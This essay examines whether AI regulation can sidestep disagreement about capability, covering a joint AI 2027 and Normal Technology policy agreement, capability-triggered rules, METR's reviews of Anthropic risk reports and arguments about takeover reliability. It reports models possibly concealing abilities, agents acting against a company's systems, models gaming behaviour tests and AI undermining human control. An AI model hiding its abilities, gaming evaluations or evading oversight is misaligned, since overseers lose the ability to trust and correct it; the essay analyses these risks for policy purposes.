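If rules can avoid the dispute, people with opposed forecasts should be able to agree on them. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make opposed forecasts, and their authors made the best-known attempt at such agreement in a joint essay, published in Asterisk in November 2025. They disagreed about when to expect *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI in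 many jobs for at least another 50 years.

They nevertheless agreed on several policies:

- Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate the models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside researchers should have legal protection for safety research.
- Governments should employ people with enough technical expertise to follow what AI can do and how it is spreading.
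- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, which include nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

*AI 2027* adds that it might make sense to give AI important responsibilities later, once someone has rigorously shown that this is safe. The ban on AI control of critical systems is therefore a rule for current systems, and a future dispute about lifting it would be partly about what AI can do.

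The group also jointly forecast that in early 2029 the world would still look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 makes this forecast look much too cautious. Mathematics admittedly needs no laboratory, and Alpöge guided the approach, but the forecast still had more than two years left, and the part of the work that needed a human had already become quite small.

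None of the shared proposals depended on that forecast. The case for auditors and whistleblower protection didn't assume that AI couldn't do mathematics or that discoveries were years away. Warning governments about secret advances seems more urgent now, since an AI that can prove a famous conjecture is more likely to be useful for AI research. The reason for banning AI control of critical systems is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, and an AI that is better at mathematics may be no easier to direct.

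The essay is weaker evidence for separating policy from capability than it first appears. It grew out of a two-day workshop at which some of its authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They all expected AI to pass most existing benchmarks soon, and none would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. People who expect similar things of AI in 2027 can easily agree on rules for that year, even if they disagree about 2035. A better test would have included someone like Bender, who disputes what the systems can do today, or someone who expected superintelligence within a year.

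### Where the agreement stops

Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Examples are better software security and early warning systems. The main alternative is to restrict access to dangerous models, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. In their original essay of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such restrictions are hard to enforce because many groups can train or copy a model. They also thought restrictions leave control with a few companies, so one failure does more damage.

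The choice between resilience and restriction depends on what AI can do much more than these objections do, because resilience works only if society survives the initial harm. Suppose restricting access to a model would sacrifice $1 billion in benefits but prevent an irreparable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. Someone who puts the chance of that catastrophe at 1% expects the restriction to prevent $10 billion of damage and supports it. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% expects it to prevent $100 million and opposes it. Even if they share the same values and agree on every audit, no decision about whether to release the model will satisfy both.

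In Jotwell, the law professor Paul Ohm (2026) reviews Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that aggressive safety laws would be premature. They compare such laws with trying to prepare for computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could have planned usefully for an industrial world but not for later inventions. Ohm notes that the argument applies to laws like the vetoed SB 1047 and still allows rules about deepfakes, lost jobs and other present harms. The argument depends on a forecast, because a law is premature only if the danger is far off. If AI advances as far in three years as Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to in thirty, legislators who waited will have no law when they need one.

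Ohm finds most of this persuasive but thinks it relies too heavily on resilience. He would rather it addressed the power of the few companies and investors that control AI, since those investors' profits are the obvious reason AI might do runaway harm. This objection is easier to separate from capability, because employers and governments can abuse concentrated power with poor software as well as good, as Blix and Glimmer argued about visas and wages.

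By September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had changed some of their views. In their essay on the loss-of-control incidents, they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now think AI agents may soon make cyberattacks so widespread that governments should act urgently. A year earlier they had told readers of AI as Normal Technology that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their views. That claim was about how slowly AI changes the economy, and faster progress in cybersecurity doesn't refute it. But their advice on safety evidently did depend on what AI could do.

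They still don't want blanket restrictions on models. They want companies and governments to find specific risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and invest in defences against each. They also recommend better methods for controlling agents, and think standards for how AI companies run themselves should be one of the main ways to set the pace of development.

They also say that AI companies should be legally liable for what their agents do. Liability applies once somebody has suffered harm. A skeptic who thinks the agents are harmless can support it, since a company would then never have to pay. Hugging Face would have to prove only what OpenAI's agents did to its systems, not how clever they were in general. Liability has the same limit as resilience. A court can make a company pay for a break-in, but no company could pay for a pandemic, and there might be nobody left to sue after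 a permanent loss of human control.

### When a developer gains by looking weak

A rule triggered by a model's capability gives AI companies a reason to want their products to seem less powerful, at least to regulators. If scoring above some level brings new duties or a delay, the developer saves money when its model scores below that level. Critics of hype usually assume that companies want their products to seem powerful.

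A developer can honestly report a result that keeps its model outside a rule based on capability. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose that 30% is its true success rate, that attempts are independent, and that a rule applies to any model with at least an even chance of success. A developer who measures success per attempt reports 30%, and the rule doesn't apply. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which would bring the model under the rule. Either figure would be an honest report, but the second is a better measure of the danger because attackers can usually try more than once.

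Training compute is harder to understate than ability, which is a good reason for California and the EU to use it. Even so, Article 52 of the AI Act lets a company whose model exceeds the EU's threshold argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the company's best argument may well be that the model isn't very capable.

AI companies already use capability triggers in their own safety policies, and these have caused disputes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses the danger that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's report also announces updated thresholds for automated research and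 for biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold may improve it, but it also means that a company can rewrite a rule meant to constrain it.

METR's disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic understated anything on purpose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders can't do much better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions mean the public must take on trust a judgement about whether a trigger has been met.

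Honest testers also find it increasingly difficult to say what a model can't do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A test that is too easy shows only a minimum level of ability. METR used other evidence, including some from Anthropic, to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

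Rules triggered by a company's own claims can help here. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which covers understatement as well as exaggeration. If a developer is listed on a stock market, regulators can also compare what it tells them with what it tells investors, and a company that gives conflicting accounts of its models risks someone noticing. According to Mowshowitz's summary, one of the facts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, holds against the company is that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. That figure may appeal to investors, and it is also relevant to whether AI is automating AI research.

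### When weakness is the safety argument

Limited ability can also be the main reason for thinking a model is safe. Anthropic's August report argues that there is a low risk from *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, though it lists as a limitation that their concealed abilities might be stronger than the company believes.

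Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

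The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That makes the criticism more credible.

People who think AI is weak should find this safety argument easy to accept. A model that can't carry out a long and complicated plan can't carry out one to escape human control, whatever its aims. The skeptic and the developer then agree, for the same reason, that the risk is low. But the argument weakens each time the models improve, and it will eventually stop holding. METR (2025) relied partly on "the limited capabilities of Opus 4" when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in October 2025, and Anthropic's models had improved a great deal by the time METR used the same kind of reason again.

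Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, makes the argument more precise by distinguishing capability from reliability. He thinks today's agents can do remarkable things but can't do them reliably, and that this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. A takeover might need hundreds of steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 300 steps about 5% of the time, but at 99.9% it completes them about 74% of the time. So an improvement that customers would barely notice on a short task could remove most of the protection. Skorburg expects the gap to close, and he worries more about how people will rebuild their work around AI to close it.

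A law that requires companies to show that their models are safe can't avoid the dispute over capability if companies can comply by arguing that their models aren't able to do any harm. Legislators could also require companies to describe what would keep people safe if a model turned out to be more capable than its developer thinks. Skeptics could accept that requirement because it doesn't assume the model is more capable, and people who believe AI is highly capable would want it anyway.

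Auditors would still need a way to check the second answer, and Ajeya Cotra doubts that they have one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She therefore thinks it is too early to talk of auditing and verifying. *AI 2027*'s authors, Narayanan and Kapoor could all support the proposal for independent audits without agreeing about the future, but an auditor who started today could check whether a company had followed its own safety plan much more easily than whether the plan would work.
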